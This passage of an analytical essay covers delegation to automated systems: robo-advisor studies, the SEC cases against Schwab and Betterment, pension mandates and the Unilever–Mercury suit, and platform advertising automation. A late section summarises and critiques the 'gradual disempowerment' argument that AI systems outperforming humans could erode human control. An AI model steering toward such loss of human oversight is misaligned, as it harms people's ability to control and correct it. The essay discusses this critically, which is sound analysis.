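The new portfolios had slightly lower expected returns than the old ones (3.03 percent a year instead of 3.22) but much lower volatility (7.8 percent instead of 9.3). The Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the safe rate divided by volatility, rose by 16 percent. People who had held few shares, foreign investments and index funds gained the most.

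These estimates are based on how each holding moves with the world stock market, so they leave out costs. Vanguard charged up to 0.30 percent a year for the advice. On $400,000, fund costs fell from $920 to $400 a year, but the fee added $1,200, so the total rose by $680 to $1,600. Subtracting all these costs would cut the improvement in the Sharpe ratio to roughly 9 percent. Clients also saved about six hours, which Rossi and Utkus value at around $450 a year. That offsets most of the increase, at least for a client who would rather not spend those hours on her investments.

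Rossi and Utkus call their results "descriptive rather than causal". They counted only clients who stayed at least six months, which leaves out anyone who quickly regretted joining and left. However, the software chose the new portfolios by its own rules, so most clients probably would not have made the same changes themselves. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there to get access to the data.

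### More risk at a German bank

*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 11,145 people who used a robo-advisor at a German online bank between 2014 and 2017. About 40 percent were already clients of the bank, so the researchers could also see their earlier investments and any they still managed themselves.

After joining, these clients raised the share of their portfolios in risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of about 45 percent. They also held a wider range of investments, fewer of them German, and raised their share in index funds by 20.6 points. The changes were smaller for people who had used a human adviser. Their index-fund share rose by 4.7 points, compared with 21.2 for people who had invested alone.

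Taking more risk benefits only investors who were taking too little. Clients also bought investments more often after joining, and Loos and colleagues had not yet calculated whether the trading costs offset some of the benefit.

The bank advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times. Clients who joined after an advertisement changed how they invested at least as much as those who joined without one. This is some evidence that the service itself made a difference, because if people had joined after already deciding to invest differently, the changes should have been largest among those who joined without a prompt. The bank also randomly excluded about 7,000 clients from its campaigns. Comparing them with the clients it contacted would be a better test, which the researchers planned to run.

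Scheurle (2016), in *The Effect of Robo-Advice on Stock Market Participation*, found that German bank clients were more likely to enter the stock market after being invited to use robo-advice.

### When Wealthfront cut its minimum to $500

On July 7, 2015, Wealthfront lowered its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used the sudden change to find out whom the old minimum had excluded. They defined the middle class as people with between $1,000 and $42,000 in liquid assets, the second and third fifths of the US population.

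This group's share of new clients roughly doubled, from about 15 to 31 percent. Before Wealthfront lowered its minimum, more than half of its middle-class clients had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to start with less. The poorest fifth of the population still didn't join. Some of them may have had debts to pay or no money to spare.

Reher and Sokolinski used a mathematical model to estimate that the new clients' benefit equaled 0.8 percent of lifetime consumption. The figure was 1.7 percent for people over 55 and 0.6 percent for those under 35. Many younger people would have saved $5,000 eventually, so the lower minimum only let them start sooner. Without the better diversification, the overall gain would have been 70 percent smaller.

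For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the estimated benefit of 0.8 percent is $320 a year. The model assumes that Wealthfront's portfolios earn about 2 percentage points a year more than the ones people build themselves, which is only $100 a year on a $5,000 account. Much of the estimated benefit must therefore come from lower risk or from money the client has yet to save, but nobody has followed these clients long enough to check.

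The comparison portfolios came from people who had used Wealthfront's free online tool to review their investments. Commenting on an earlier version of the paper in *Discussion of “Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management”*, Reuter (2022) warned that results from such a selected group are difficult to extrapolate to everyone who might be offered the service. Reher and Sokolinski think less sophisticated investors would gain even more, since they make worse mistakes when investing on their own. That is plausible for those who join and stay, but an average across everyone offered the service would also include people who ignore it.

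### Trust, human advisers and overriding the software

In a 2012 field study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, a German broker offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 active clients. Only about 5 percent accepted, and most of them hardly followed it. Rossi and Utkus think robo-advisors work better partly because the software places the trades, so the client doesn't have to act on each recommendation.

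Many people are still reluctant to consult software. In an experiment that Filiz, Judek and Lorenz describe in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, participants used the robo-advisor in only about 40 percent of cases, even when deciding for somebody else. Letting people adjust the advice may help, since the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could change its answers, even slightly.

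Vanguard's clients could ask their human adviser to change the portfolio. Rossi and Utkus had no data on how often clients did this, but heard that it was rare. That could mean clients were satisfied or didn't feel qualified to object. The study also suggests that contact with a human adviser makes people more likely to join and less likely to leave. Vanguard, which sells both digital and human advice, notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether digital clients might switch to human advisers.

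The German bank's clients logged in 73 percent more often after delegating their investments to the robo-advisor. But a client can look at her holdings every day without learning why the provider chose them.

### How Schwab earned money from its clients' cash

A provider's own interests can affect any choice it makes for the client. The German bank's software listed funds from cheapest to most expensive, so it didn't favor funds from the bank's parent company. The bank could easily have put those funds first, and many clients would probably have accepted the suggestion.

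Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee. Each portfolio held 6 percent to almost 30 percent of its total in cash, depending on the client's profile. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Suppose the saver puts in $10,000 and the software holds 10 percent of it in cash. If the bank earns 2.6 percent on her $1,000 and pays her 0.1 percent, it keeps $25 a year. A rival charging 0.25 percent of the whole account would collect the same amount. If the $1,000 could have earned 3 percent in bonds, holding it in cash costs her $29 a year in lost income, which wouldn't appear on any bill.

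Cash can be a sensible holding for someone who may need money soon. In a case it settled in June 2022, the SEC objected to what Schwab had told clients about the amount of cash in their portfolios. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab said in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the cash level and that the service sought optimal returns. But Schwab's own analysis showed that, in most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said Schwab had actually based the cash level on how much money it wanted to make.

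Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to affected clients, without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million of this was profit from the conduct plus interest, and $135 million was a penalty.

The saver could see the $1,000 of cash in her account, and Schwab disclosed that it earned income from clients' cash. But she could not easily discover that this income had influenced the amount, because she would have needed to know how much cash the software would have chosen if Schwab's bank earned nothing from it. Other companies' portfolios could have given her a clue. Vanguard's service, for example, cut its clients' average cash holding to 2 percent, though those clients may have had different needs.

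### The losses Betterment failed to harvest

In April 2023, the SEC settled a case with Betterment over problems with its tax-loss harvesting from 2016 to 2019. Betterment hadn't told clients that it had changed how often its software scanned some accounts for losses, or that a programming limit affected other accounts. Two coding errors also stopped the software from harvesting some losses.

More than 25,000 accounts lost a total of about $4 million in possible tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to affected clients, without admitting or denying the findings.

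Unlike the Schwab case, the Betterment case mainly involved faulty execution and poor disclosure, and Betterment doesn't seem to have profited from the missed trades. But the error was even harder for a client to notice, because account statements list only the trades the software made. To find the missed ones, she would have had to compare her holdings with market prices every day and work out which losses she could legally use.

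### What an adviser owes a client

The SEC could bring both cases because US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to their clients under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The duty has two main parts:

- **Care:** the adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her goals.
- **Loyalty:** the adviser must not put its own interests first, and must disclose conflicts clearly enough for the client to give informed consent.

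An adviser can break these rules through carelessness, so the SEC doesn't always have to prove that the adviser meant to mislead anyone. But the duty doesn't ban conflicts of interest, so Schwab could keep cash in its portfolios as long as the advice was in clients' interests and they understood the conflict. This protection is weak for someone who never reads the disclosure or can't judge how much the conflict costs her.

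Google and Meta generally owe advertisers much less than robo-advisors owe investors. The law usually treats the boot shop's owner as a customer who buys advertising space under a contract. She can complain about a broken promise or a false statement, but she normally can't demand that the bidding software put her profit ahead of the platform's revenue.

Some laws and proposals go further. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Google and Meta, to give advertisers daily information on request about the price of each advertisement. They must also provide data that lets advertisers verify performance independently. In the United States, the AMERICA Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2023, proposed requiring the largest advertising intermediaries to act in their customers' best interests, a duty much closer to an adviser's.

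A full fiduciary duty would be hard to apply to an advertising auction. If two boot shops both use Google's bidding software, winning a valuable click for one means the other loses it, whereas two savers can buy the same index fund without either losing out. A narrower duty would avoid this problem by requiring a platform to disclose when its own revenue affects a bid, a minimum price or a recommended budget.

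### Bigger services, low fees and several closures

The top five US robo-advisors managed $30.4 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020, according to Reher and Sokolinski. Vanguard's main service had $115 billion in early 2019. By June 30, 2024, the larger of Vanguard's two services had $324 billion, according to The Wealth Advisor (2024). These totals overstate the number of new investors, because Vanguard and Schwab moved existing clients' money into their services at launch, and rising markets also increased the totals.

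Wealthfront managed $2.4 billion in 2015. The prospectus for its December 2025 Nasdaq listing reported about $88 billion on its platform at the end of July 2025, including money in cash accounts. Those accounts brought in most of its revenue, which may surprise savers who think of Wealthfront as an investment adviser. Unlike Schwab's clients, people with these accounts choose how much cash to hold.

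Small accounts bring in very little revenue for robo-advisors. A 0.25 percent fee on $500 is $1.25 a year, and in 2015 Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000. It said it was betting that less wealthy clients would eventually save enough to become profitable. At the time, Betterment charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the client made regular deposits. On $500, that fee came to 7.2 percent a year, more than most portfolios could be expected to earn.

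Some large banks have given up on the business. Goldman Sachs sold its robo-advisor to Betterment in 2024, JPMorgan discontinued its own, and UBS announced that it would close one, according to Wikipedia's *Robo advisor*. When a service closes, the client has to move her investments. If the new provider won't accept the funds she holds and she has to sell them at a $600 profit, she would owe $90 in tax at a 15 percent rate, which is more than three years of fees at 0.25 percent on $10,000.

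## Investment mandates and benchmarks as an older case

A pension fund with £1 billion to invest can negotiate its terms, whereas a saver mostly has to accept those a robo-advisor offers. The fund sets out its terms in a mandate, the written goal and limits that an investor gives a portfolio manager. Pension funds were delegating this way decades before Performance Max. Even with help from lawyers and consultants, they found it hard to write a goal that a manager couldn't meet in a way they hadn't intended.

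### What goes into a mandate

The trustees, who run a pension fund for its members, judge the manager against a benchmark, which is an index or reference portfolio. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. A simple mandate might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60 percent in a share index, 40 percent in cash |
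| Target | Beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year over three years |
| Permitted assets | Listed shares and cash, with no borrowing |
| Risk limit | Tracking error of no more than 4 percent |
| Reporting | Every holding and trade, each quarter |
| Termination | The trustees can dismiss the manager at a month's notice |

The benchmark separates the manager's results from the market's. If shares rise by 20 percent, even a poor manager makes money, so the trustees need to know whether a cheap index fund would have made more.

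Paul Myners recommended explicit written mandates in his 2001 review of institutional investment in the UK. According to Mondaq's *The Unilever/MAM Case*, he wanted each mandate to cover the objective, benchmark and risk limits, the manager's approach, and the period over which the trustees would judge her. The trustees would agree not to dismiss her before then for poor returns alone. The government adopted this as best practice.

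Trustees give managers goals instead of lists of trades because they are paying for knowledge they lack. They may meet only a few times a year, so a list of shares to buy would soon be out of date. They also can't easily check how a manager earns her returns. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?*, point out that investors see snapshots of a portfolio while the manager trades all the time.

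### Beating the benchmark by taking more risk

Suppose shares return 5 percent a year more than cash on average, with a volatility of 16 percent. The manager doesn't know which shares will do well, so she buys the whole index. To reach her target, she puts 80 percent of the money in shares instead of 60.

| | Benchmark | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60% | 80% |
| Expected return above cash | 3% | 4% |
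| Volatility | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Tracking error | 0% | 3.2% |

Suppose a fund's benchmark is 60 percent shares and 40 percent cash, and its manager holds 80 percent shares. If shares return 5 points more than cash on average, she beats the benchmark by an average of 1 point. This takes no skill, and her portfolio carries a third more risk. In a year when shares fall 20 percent and cash earns nothing, the benchmark loses 12 percent and she loses 16. The trustees could have got the same result without her by moving a fifth of the fund from cash into shares.

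The manager has kept to the mandate, including its limit on tracking error, just as the bidding software met the boot shop's ROAS target while reducing the owner's profit. The Sharpe ratio would have shown that she added no risk-adjusted return, because it is 0.31 for both portfolios.

### Roll on tracking error

Managers began to minimise tracking error because of how clients judge them. According to *On Portfolio Optimization*, theory suggests that investors should care about the variance of the portfolio's whole return, but a manager whose clients compare her with a benchmark has reason to watch the difference instead. The economist Richard Roll worked out the consequences in *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992). (He used "tracking error" for the difference in returns itself, as *Tracking Error* notes, but practitioners usually mean its standard deviation.)

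The variance of a portfolio has three parts:

portfolio variance = benchmark variance + 2 × covariance + tracking error²

The covariance measures how much the manager's departures from the benchmark rise and fall with the benchmark. In the example, the portfolio's variance is 12.8², or about 164. The benchmark contributes 92, the covariance term 61 and the squared tracking error 10. A manager who minimises tracking error therefore ignores the covariance term, which accounts for most of the risk she has added.

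Roll assumes that the manager knows each asset's expected return and risk, can sell short, and wants the lowest tracking error for a given expected gain over the benchmark. He proves that she should make the same changes to the benchmark portfolio whatever it contains. If the benchmark is badly diversified, her portfolio will keep most of the benchmark's faults.

Suppose the benchmark has 60 percent in share fund A and 40 percent in cash. Fund B has the same expected return and volatility as A, but the two move independently. The manager again has to beat the benchmark by 1 point.

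| Portfolio | A | B | Cash | Expected return above cash | Volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60% | 0% | 40% | 3% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Lowest tracking error | 70% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| Lowest volatility | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4% | 9.1% | 7.2% |

The last portfolio is the best for pension fund members because it has the higher expected return and less risk than even the benchmark. But its tracking error would exceed the 4 percent limit, so the manager chooses the middle one.

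Trustees can reduce the problem by also capping the portfolio's total volatility. Philippe Jorion showed in 2003 that such a cap can substantially improve the result. In the example with a single share index, a cap of 9.6 percent would have stopped the manager from holding 80 percent in shares.

Trustees often set a range for each type of asset too. *Tracking Error and Tactical Asset Allocation* (Ammann and Zimmermann, 2001) compares these ranges with statistical limits. With a range of 55 to 65 percent in shares, the manager could gain only a quarter of a point by taking more market risk and would have to gain the rest by picking good shares.

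Roll assumes that returns are known, but if the manager is wrong about B, putting 40 percent of the fund in it could be an expensive mistake. Trustees who can't judge her forecasts have a sensible reason to limit how far she strays from the benchmark, even if this sometimes rules out a better portfolio.

### Paying managers to beat the benchmark

About 80 percent of US mutual funds explicitly base managers' pay on performance relative to a benchmark, according to research by Ma, Tang and Gómez.

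Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, argue that this is hard to justify. They consider a manager who has private information about future returns and whose fee rises in a straight line with performance:

fee = a × portfolio return + b × (portfolio return − benchmark return) + fixed sum

Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of fee in *The benchmark inclusion subsidy*. They show that the manager combines the mean-variance portfolio, scaled to her share of the returns, with a fixed holding of b/(a + b) of the benchmark. She keeps the fixed holding whatever she expects from the market, because it protects her fee against swings in the benchmark.

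Suppose a and b are equal and the manager learns that shares will probably do no better than cash. She should sell all the shares, but her fixed holding is half the benchmark, so she keeps 30 percent of the fund in shares. The members then bear a volatility of 4.8 percent for no expected gain. According to Stanford GSB (1996), Admati and Pfleiderer estimate that such distortions can waste 20 to 50 percent of the value of a manager's information. They suggest paying managers a share of the portfolio's value instead.

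They also find that the benchmark doesn't make the manager work harder. If her share of the profits doubles from 1 to 2 percent, she can halve a $10 million bet to $5 million and keep her own stake at $100,000. Good research then earns her no more than before.

This result depends on the manager being free to resize her bets. Gómez and Sharma found in 2001 that it disappears when she can't sell short, which many pension funds forbid. *Carrot and stick* also defends benchmarks when the manager and the client have different attitudes to risk. In its model, an appropriate benchmark can move the portfolio towards the risk the client wants while preserving nearly all the value of the manager's information. These replies weaken the claim that benchmarks have no purpose, but they don't show that the usual published index is the right one.

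### A benchmark for each of several managers

Another problem is that large pension funds usually employ several managers, whose bets can overlap. Suppose a fund divides its money equally between a bond manager and a share manager, each with a tracking error of 3 percent. If their bets are unrelated, the whole fund's tracking error is 2.1 percent. If one buys banks' bonds and the other buys banks' shares, the fund's tracking error could be close to 3 percent, even though neither manager has broken a limit.

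van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2008), in *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management*, study a chief investment officer who allocates money to managers, each of whom chooses investments within one asset class. Their interests can differ from the officer's because nobody considers the whole portfolio, the managers may have shorter horizons, and the officer can't observe how much risk each one likes to take.

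The officer can reduce these costs by designing a benchmark for each manager. To avoid holding too many banks, for example, she could give both managers benchmarks that contain fewer of them. The benchmark works as an instruction, much as the kitchen-fitting company's conversion values did. Designing benchmarks is more valuable when the officer is less sure of the managers' appetite for risk. In an earlier version of the paper, van Binsbergen and colleagues find that choosing managers by their appetite for risk reduces the costs further, and that the best manager for an asset class may be much more or much less cautious than the officer.

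This conflicts less with Admati and Pfleiderer than it seems, because their criticism is strongest for the benchmarks clients commonly use. The officer needs good estimates of how all the assets behave to design a better benchmark, and a small pension fund may not have them.

### How common benchmarks move prices

When many managers have the same benchmark, they all want to hold the shares in it. In the simplest model by Kashyap and colleagues, which takes the fee contracts as given and assumes everyone dislikes risk equally, the price of a benchmark company's shares is

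price = expected payoff − risk discount × (1 − s),

where s is the proportion of the company's shares that managers hold regardless of price. If the expected payoff is $100 and the risk discount is $10, an ordinary company is worth $90. If managers hold 20 percent of an identical company because it is in their benchmark, its discount falls to $8 and its price rises to $92.

The same $2 appears if a benchmark company buys the ordinary one, even though the merger doesn't change either company's business. Companies in a benchmark therefore have a reason to make investments and acquisitions that others would reject. Kashyap and colleagues estimate this subsidy at 0.94 percentage points. They treat the higher institutional ownership of S&P 500 companies (83 percent, compared with 67 percent for the whole market) as a sign of benchmark-driven demand, but institutions may prefer large companies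 for other reasons.

There is better evidence that prices rise when a company joins an index. Chen and colleagues found that companies added to the S&P 500 between 1989 and 2000 had an average abnormal gain of 6.2 percent in the two months after the announcement. Some economists think prices rise because joining an index is good news about a company or makes its shares easier to trade. Kashyap and colleagues reply that prices also move after purely mechanical changes to an index, and that easier trading doesn't explain why new members' share prices start to move more closely with those of other members.

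*Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2023) models clients who choose their manager's fee. In the model, the manager can improve returns through work such as lending out shares or trading cheaply, but she bears the cost herself, and clients can't write her exact portfolio into the contract. A benchmark helps because it protects her pay from market falls she didn't cause, which makes her willing to invest more. But if every client uses one, share prices rise, expected returns fall, and each benchmark becomes less effective. Someone setting all the contracts together would use less benchmarking.

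Sockin and Xiaolan reached the opposite conclusion in 2020 with a model in which managers pay to acquire information. Kashyap and colleagues report that their main results still hold when managers have better information, so the models must differ in other ways too. Theory doesn't yet settle whether there is too much benchmarking.

### Unilever sues its manager

Unilever's pension fund tested some of these issues in court. Mercury Asset Management had managed money for the fund for about ten years when they agreed a new mandate, which started in January 1997 and covered about £1,090 million. Mercury was to beat the benchmark by 1 percent a year over at least three years. In normal circumstances, its return was not expected to be more than 3 percent below the benchmark in any four successive quarters. Mondaq calls this clause unusual.

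| Period | Mercury | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| First quarter of 1998 | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Both | 20.6% | About 31% |

The yearly and quarterly returns come from PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001). Unilever dismissed Mercury in March 1998 and sued in October 1999, by which time Merrill Lynch owned the firm. The portfolio had made money throughout, so Unilever sought £130 million for the gains it had missed.

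The trustees argued that Mercury had taken careless risks. The UK share portfolio held only 43 to 63 companies, with more than three-quarters of the money in 20 of them. It had too much in general industrial companies and too little in financial ones, which did best. Unilever also complained about supervision. In her just-food.com account of the trial, Clare Harman reports that a junior manager, Alistair Lennard, had full responsibility for choosing the shares by 1994, but Unilever didn't learn this until April 1995.

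Merrill Lynch denied negligence and said the target was never a guarantee. When the case began, Mercury pointed out that it had been the fund's best-performing manager over the previous nine years, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

Much of the dispute was about the 3 percent limit, because the mandate didn't say how certain Mercury had to be of staying within it. Klein (2001), in *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit*, reports that Unilever wanted 95 percent certainty, which allows a breach one year in 20. Peter Stanyer, Mercury's head of risk control, said the industry standard allowed one year in six.

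These readings lead to very different portfolios. If returns follow a normal distribution and the manager beats the benchmark by 1 point on average, Unilever's reading allows a tracking error of 2.4 percent and Mercury's allows 4.1 percent. The unskilled manager with 80 percent in shares, whose tracking error was 3.2 percent, would breach the limit slightly more than one year in ten, which is acceptable under Mercury's reading but not under Unilever's.

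Stanyer conceded that Mercury had assumed its managers would achieve the extra 1 percent. Without that assumption, the risk was 50 percent higher, or about one year in four. Mercury had also checked calendar years, although the mandate covered any four successive quarters, which gave Mercury more chances to fail.

The client had been careless too. Wendy Mayall, the fund's chief investment officer, had set the 3 percent limit in November 1996, but the trustees hadn't discussed its details, according to Klein. Mayall admitted she had only "cast her eye over" an important performance report from Mercury. The trustees knew Mercury favoured concentrated portfolios but hadn't understood how risky that was. The judge suggested the targets were "nebulous".

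The parties settled in December 2001, after 28 days in court. Merrill Lynch paid a reported £70 million without admitting liability. Before the trial, it had reportedly offered £20 million, while Unilever wanted about £75 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms*.

Because the case settled, the court never decided what a manager owes a client who sets such a limit. CMS's *Financial services* later reported that only one other client, the Sainsbury's pension fund, was known to have recovered money in a similar claim, and that claim also settled. No reported judgment had found a fund manager negligent. A client would have to prove that returns were exceptionally bad and that negligence caused them, which means reconstructing the manager's decisions in detail.

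### Safeguards that advertisers lack

Pension funds usually divide the work among several companies. A custodian, normally a bank, holds the shares and records the trades, so the manager never holds the money. A separate company can calculate returns from the custodian's records. Advertisers have only some of these protections with Performance Max and Advantage+.

| Safeguard | Pension fund | Advertiser |
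|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Holds the assets and keeps its own record | None; the platform sells the space, spends the budget and keeps the record |
| Benchmark | An index that the manager doesn't control | None by default; a group that sees no advertisements is the closest equivalent |
| Independent measurement | Uses market prices and the custodian's records | Possible with the advertiser's own sales and a regional test |
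| Limits | Permitted assets and limits on risk | A budget, some exclusions and a target the software can miss |
| Reports | Can cover every holding and trade | Performance Max gives cost by channel but not by outside website |
| Dismissal | A new manager can take over the same assets | The advertiser can stop, but must still buy Google's or Meta's space from that company |

The lack of a custodian matters less because of the risk of theft than because it leaves the advertiser with few independent records. Unilever's lawyers could see exactly which shares Mercury had bought and compare them with an index. If the boot shop's owner suspected that Google had paid too much for her clicks, she would have to rely mainly on Google's records, and she couldn't look up a market price for the same click.

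A pension fund can look up the return on its index every day for almost nothing. An advertiser could run a holdout or regional test, but it would be slow, lose some sales, and give only a rough benchmark.

Pension funds protect themselves most readily by dismissing managers. Clare Murphy, who ran San Francisco's public pension fund at the time of the Unilever case, told PLANSPONSOR that managers who underperformed for two quarters went on a watch list. Maryland's treasurer gave underperforming managers three years. Unilever dismissed Mercury's replacement, JP Morgan, after two years of disappointing returns, according to Just Food's *UK*.

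A pension fund that changes managers can usually transfer its shares to the new manager, who sells only the ones she doesn't want. An advertiser who leaves Performance Max keeps her customer list and sales records, but Google keeps whatever its models have learned about which searchers buy her boots.

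## Whether competition pushed advertisers and investors to delegate

Trustees hire a fund manager because she knows more than they do, not because other pension funds have hired one. Some writers on AI risk expect competition to matter much more as software takes over decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that as AI systems outperform human experts, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

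They write about whole societies, and competition is only one of the pressures they describe. Applied to a market of shops, the competitive part of the argument has five premises:

1. Software does the work better or more cheaply than people.
2. When one shop adopts it, rival shops do worse.
3. Those rivals must adopt it too, or shrink.
4. By adopting it, they give up control.
5. What they give up eventually includes the choice of goals.

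*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that competition can push companies and states into harmful policies, but questions whether that pressure is stronger than people's reasons for keeping control. It also distinguishes giving up oversight from giving up ownership. Someone could compete by letting AI systems earn as much as possible for her without ever checking on them, and still own the money. Competition might likewise lead the boot shop's owner to stop setting bids, but it gives her no reason to hand over her profits.

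Jedlička objects instead that these scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out people who notice what is happening and resist.

### When a rival's software hurts the shop

It is fairly safe to assume that software bids better than people do, even though most published gains count sales credited to ads, whether or not the ads caused them. Whether a rival's software hurts a boot shop depends on whether the two shops want the same customers.

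Suppose two shops sell the same boots and compete for 100 clicks in second-price auctions with a minimum price of 50 cents. Half the clicks are worth $4 to either shop and half are worth nothing, but the owners can't tell which are which. Both bid the average value, $2, for every click. The winner pays $2, so on average neither shop makes any money.

The rival then adopts software that recognises the good clicks. It bids $4 for those and ignores the rest, so it wins 50 good clicks at $2 each and makes $100. The boot shop wins the 50 worthless clicks and loses $25. Its owner can stop bidding, but then she gets no clicks. If she adopts the same software, both shops bid $4 for each good click, so the price rises to $4 and neither makes any money, as before.

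When the shops want different customers, one shop's automation can help the other. Suppose half the clicks come from people with wide feet and are worth $4 each, but only to the boot shop. The other half come from parents and are worth $4 each, but only to the rival, which sells children's boots. When the rival automates, it stops bidding for people with wide feet. The boot shop still bids $2 by hand, but it now gets those 50 clicks for 50 cents each and makes $175.

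Most real competitors probably fall somewhere between these cases. The pressure to follow should be strongest among shops that sell nearly identical products.

### Three games that end with everyone automated

Firms that automate because of competition may still be better off afterwards. The table gives invented monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, for two firms that can run their advertising by hand or let software do it.

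| Game | Both manual | One automates | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful race | 10 each | 12 for the adopter, 7 for the other | 8 each |
| Useful upgrade | 10 each | 12 for the adopter, 7 for the other | 11 each |
| Withdrawn option | No longer possible | No longer possible | 8 each |

The harmful race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm earns more by automating, whether or not the other does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the other stays manual, and 8 instead of 7 if the other automates. Both therefore automate and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both stayed manual.

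*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a few governments and AI companies could escape such a dilemma by cooperating, because they would face it repeatedly and AI could help them coordinate. Advertisers would find this much harder because there are too many of them, they can't see one another's settings, and an agreement between competitors about how to bid might break competition law.

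The useful upgrade puts more pressure on a firm to follow its rival, since staying manual costs it 4 instead of 1. But both firms end up richer than they started, so strong competitive pressure is not by itself a sign of harm.

In the withdrawn-option case, the platform stops offering manual advertising and each firm earns 8. The result looks the same as that of the harmful race, but the firms don't have to be competitors. For example, one could sell boots in Canada and the other kitchens in Scotland.

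Adoption figures can't show which of the three games is being played, because both firms automate in all of them. A typical performance test can't separate the race from the upgrade either, because it switches one advertiser to automation while its rivals don't change. In both games, that advertiser would gain 20 percent, from 10 to 12. Meta's tests of Advantage+ shopping campaigns compared advertisers' own campaigns in this way, so they can't show how much of the gain remains once competitors automate too.

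A platform could turn automation on for every boot seller in some randomly chosen regions and off for every boot seller elsewhere. Firms in the automated regions would earn less than those in the manual regions if automation were a harmful race (8 against 10), and more if it were a useful upgrade (11 against 10). The platform would need the firms' actual profits, which its own sales counts don't include.

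It could also restore the manual option for some advertisers. A firm that lost the option and has no close rivals would take it, and its profit would rise from 8 back to 10, but a firm in a race with rivals would not go back to manual control alone, because its profit would fall from 8 to 7.

Advertising prices are weaker evidence. Meta (2026) reports that the average price of an advertisement on its apps was 14 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though it showed 10 percent more advertisements. If each advertisement also brought 14 percent more sales, the cost per sale would stay the same and Meta would keep the whole gain. If each brought 20 percent more, the cost per sale would fall by 5 percent. Prices can also rise because more businesses want to advertise, so the 14 percent increase doesn't show that competition has wiped out advertisers' gains.

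### What the adoption figures can support

By April 2025, more than one million advertisers were using Performance Max, according to a Google figure that AdExchanger reported. Some of them probably never chose the product, because Google had converted their Smart Shopping or Local campaigns to it in 2022.

Advantage+ accounts for 60 to 70 percent of Hawke Media's spending on Meta. Jeremy Schulkin of Hawke told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ has "not yet replaced a full account structure" because many brands are still testing it. One agency's spending is weak evidence about the whole market.

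Meta (2025) reported an annual rate of $60 billion for its end-to-end AI advertising tools in the third quarter of 2025, about 29 percent of its annualized revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, the annual rate reported for Advantage+ was $75 billion, about 31 percent of annualized revenue, based on the $60.8 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for that quarter.

Both figures are minimums, and they may not cover the same products. But if they are roughly right, about two-thirds of Meta's revenue still comes from outside these tools, a share that changed little in nine months. This fits better with advertisers automating some decisions and keeping others, since Meta's software still chooses who sees an advertisement when these tools are off. The figures are hard to reconcile with a race in which firms must quickly adopt full automation or shrink.

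Large brands have resisted automated creative in particular. Hayley Owen of Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she had not yet found a client willing to let Meta's AI tools change its ads, because clients had put so much work into their brands. Aaron Edwards of The Charles Group said most of his clients worried about the legal risks of using AI-generated images without disclosing it. If competitors were taking their customers with automated creative, we would expect more of these brands to adopt it.

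Rivalry also has to compete with several simpler explanations for adoption.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between advertisers | Shops automate soon after their closest competitors | Adoption totals don't show who followed whom |
| Platform power | Adoption jumps when a manual option closes | Google converted older campaigns to Performance Max |
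| Defaults | New campaigns use automation more than old ones | Meta's new campaigns start with automation on |
| Lost data | Shops with many iPhone customers automate first | The timing fits Advantage+ better than Google's products |
| Saved labour | Owners without specialists automate first, even without rivals | Specialists report saving time; we know less about small owners |

The evidence for platform power is strongest for Google. In the 2024 antitrust ruling, the court found that Google could raise prices without losing advertisers. It also found that advertisers would not normally replace search advertising with another kind, according to AdExchanger. An advertiser who dislikes Google's automation therefore has few good alternatives, whatever her rivals do.

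Defaults probably matter most for small businesses. PPC Land reports that new Meta campaigns start with automation turned on. An owner who accepts those settings may never have compared them with manual ones.

Saved labour alone could be reason enough to delegate. Suppose software saves the boot shop's owner five hours a week and she values her time at $30 an hour. The saving is worth about $650 a month, which is what she earns on 13 pairs of boots before advertising costs. She would come out ahead even if the software sold 12 fewer pairs a month than she would by running the ads herself, and even if there were no other boot shops.

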